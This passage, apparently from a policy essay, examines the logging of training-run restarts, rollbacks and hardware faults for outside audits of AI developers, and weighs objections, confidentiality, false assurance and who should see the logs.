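- two checkpoints for each rollback, the one restored and the last one on the erased branch, or 80 in all

Those 170 checkpoints would take up 391 terabytes, less than a tenth of the full amount. If training is deterministic, engineers can rebuild a deleted checkpoint by replaying at most 5,000 steps and check it against the hash. Otherwise, even the smallest rounding difference changes the hash, so the auditor can check only the checkpoints that still exist.

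### Objections to logging

One objection to logging these events is that no one has shown that a restart, rollback or realistic hardware fault changes a large model's behavior more than it varies between runs without them. The K2 team's practice is consistent with a mild version of this view, since the team treats automatic restarts as routine, but it still published its logs.

This objection is a good reason not to keep every checkpoint or delay a release over each restart. It is a weaker argument against logging a few kilobytes of text, particularly since researchers need such records to find out whether the events matter. It also doesn't apply to interventions that change the training recipe, such as a new data mix or a lower learning rate.

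Trade secrets are a more practical concern, because a log could reveal a developer's data mix, learning rates, cluster size or hardware failure rate. OpenAI cited competition, along with safety, when it withheld GPT-4's training details.

The Redwood review shows that this conflict can be partly resolved. The reviewer at first lacked information he needed to judge OpenAI's main claims, and OpenAI then answered his most important questions. But it withheld the amount of reinforcement learning, the stage in which graders had seen the reasoning, because it considered the figure commercially sensitive.

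Without that number, the reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. At that size, if seeing the reasoning had changed the grader's score in only 1% of the affected 1.5% of attempts, the changed scores would still cover 1.5 billion tokens, perhaps enough to change what the model learned to write. An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could have received the real figure. Shavit also designed his system to keep developers' models, data and settings private.

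Large runs could also produce too many entries for anyone to read. Salpekar and colleagues give a failure rate of one every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which would mean 7,200 failures in a 90-day run. The log entries would take up only about 29 megabytes, but an important event could easily go unnoticed among them.

Software should sort the log entries automatically. A restart from the latest checkpoint with matching hashes needs only one line. Repeated attempts from one checkpoint can be grouped, such as K2-Horizon's forty or more from step 200,500. People would then read the entries in which data, code or settings changed, or in which the run went back further than usual. K2-Horizon's largest model had 43 rollbacks across pre-training and mid-training, which one person could review in a day or two.

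False assurance is harder to prevent, because a detailed log can look trustworthy even if someone has left out the one event that matters. The Redwood review raises a similar problem with OpenAI's evidence. It found the evidence fairly reassuring if OpenAI was reporting honestly, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed the company had chosen what to report.

If someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest hash, linked hashes can reveal changes to old entries, but not whether those entries were true when written. Auditors can look for missing events by comparing the log with other records, such as the hours of GPU time used. In the invented run from the first section, the chips computed 3,680 steps, but only 3,000 are part of the accepted trajectory. If the log explained only 100 of the extra 680, the auditor would know to ask about the other 580. Auditors could also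 replay randomly chosen stretches of the run, because the developer couldn't predict which ones they would check.

Developers can log only the faults they detect, and most silent errors cause no visible failure. A log with no hardware faults may therefore mean only that the developer didn't look for them. The log should state which detectors were running and which calculations they covered.

Logging can still help with faults discovered after training ends, as long as the developer has kept the record of which machines did which work.

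### Who should see the log

Developers could keep a log to themselves, show it to an auditor or publish it. These options differ in how much an outsider can check:

| Option | What an outsider can check | Main weakness | Nearest example or supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal log | Nothing, unless the developer shares it | The developer can edit or delete it | ByteDance's records for tracing faults |
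| Internal log, with hashes held by a third party | That nobody has changed the log since | The original entries may be false or incomplete | Choi and colleagues' advance commitment to a random seed |
| Summary for an auditor | Whether the developer's account makes sense | The developer chooses what to include | OpenAI's exchange with Redwood Research |
| Full log for an auditor, with replays | Causes, changes and selected stretches of training | Cost, and the need for confidentiality | Shavit's proposal for inspectors |
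| Publication | Most of the above, for anyone with enough computing power | Competitors can see it too | Meta AI's OPT-175B logbook, Marin and the K2 team |

Some of these people and organisations had aims other than safety audits. Meta AI published its logbook to help other researchers, and Choi and colleagues wanted a way to prove what data a model was trained on. Redwood Research supports outside review of companies' safety evidence and has offered to do more of it, but its review doesn't call for a log of restarts or hardware faults.

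For large runs, the first two options are easy to justify. Most of the information already exists in job schedulers, monitoring software and engineers' messages, and a third party that holds only hashes learns nothing about the model. The main drawback is the engineering time needed to combine the records and keep them accurate. Redwood estimated that Anthropic could have built a fairly reliable check for its reward errors in a couple of person-weeks. A log covering a whole cluster would probably take longer.

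Giving an auditor full access to the log is worth the extra burden when a safety claim depends on how training went. For example, a developer might argue that a model's written reasoning is reliable because no grader ever saw it. Training records might establish that, whereas tests of the finished model can't. If the claim rests only on such tests, a summary of the log may be enough, provided the auditor can ask for more if the model behaves unexpectedly.

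Publishing the logs is most useful for research. The K2 team's logs let outsiders count spikes in parts of the run that were later rolled back, which few other developers have made possible. Requiring every company to publish this much detail would be harder to justify while there is so little evidence on how these events affect model behaviour. It could also make engineers less candid. They might leave out of a public log that a hardware fault had not been ruled out, and a private log that included this would be more useful to an auditor.
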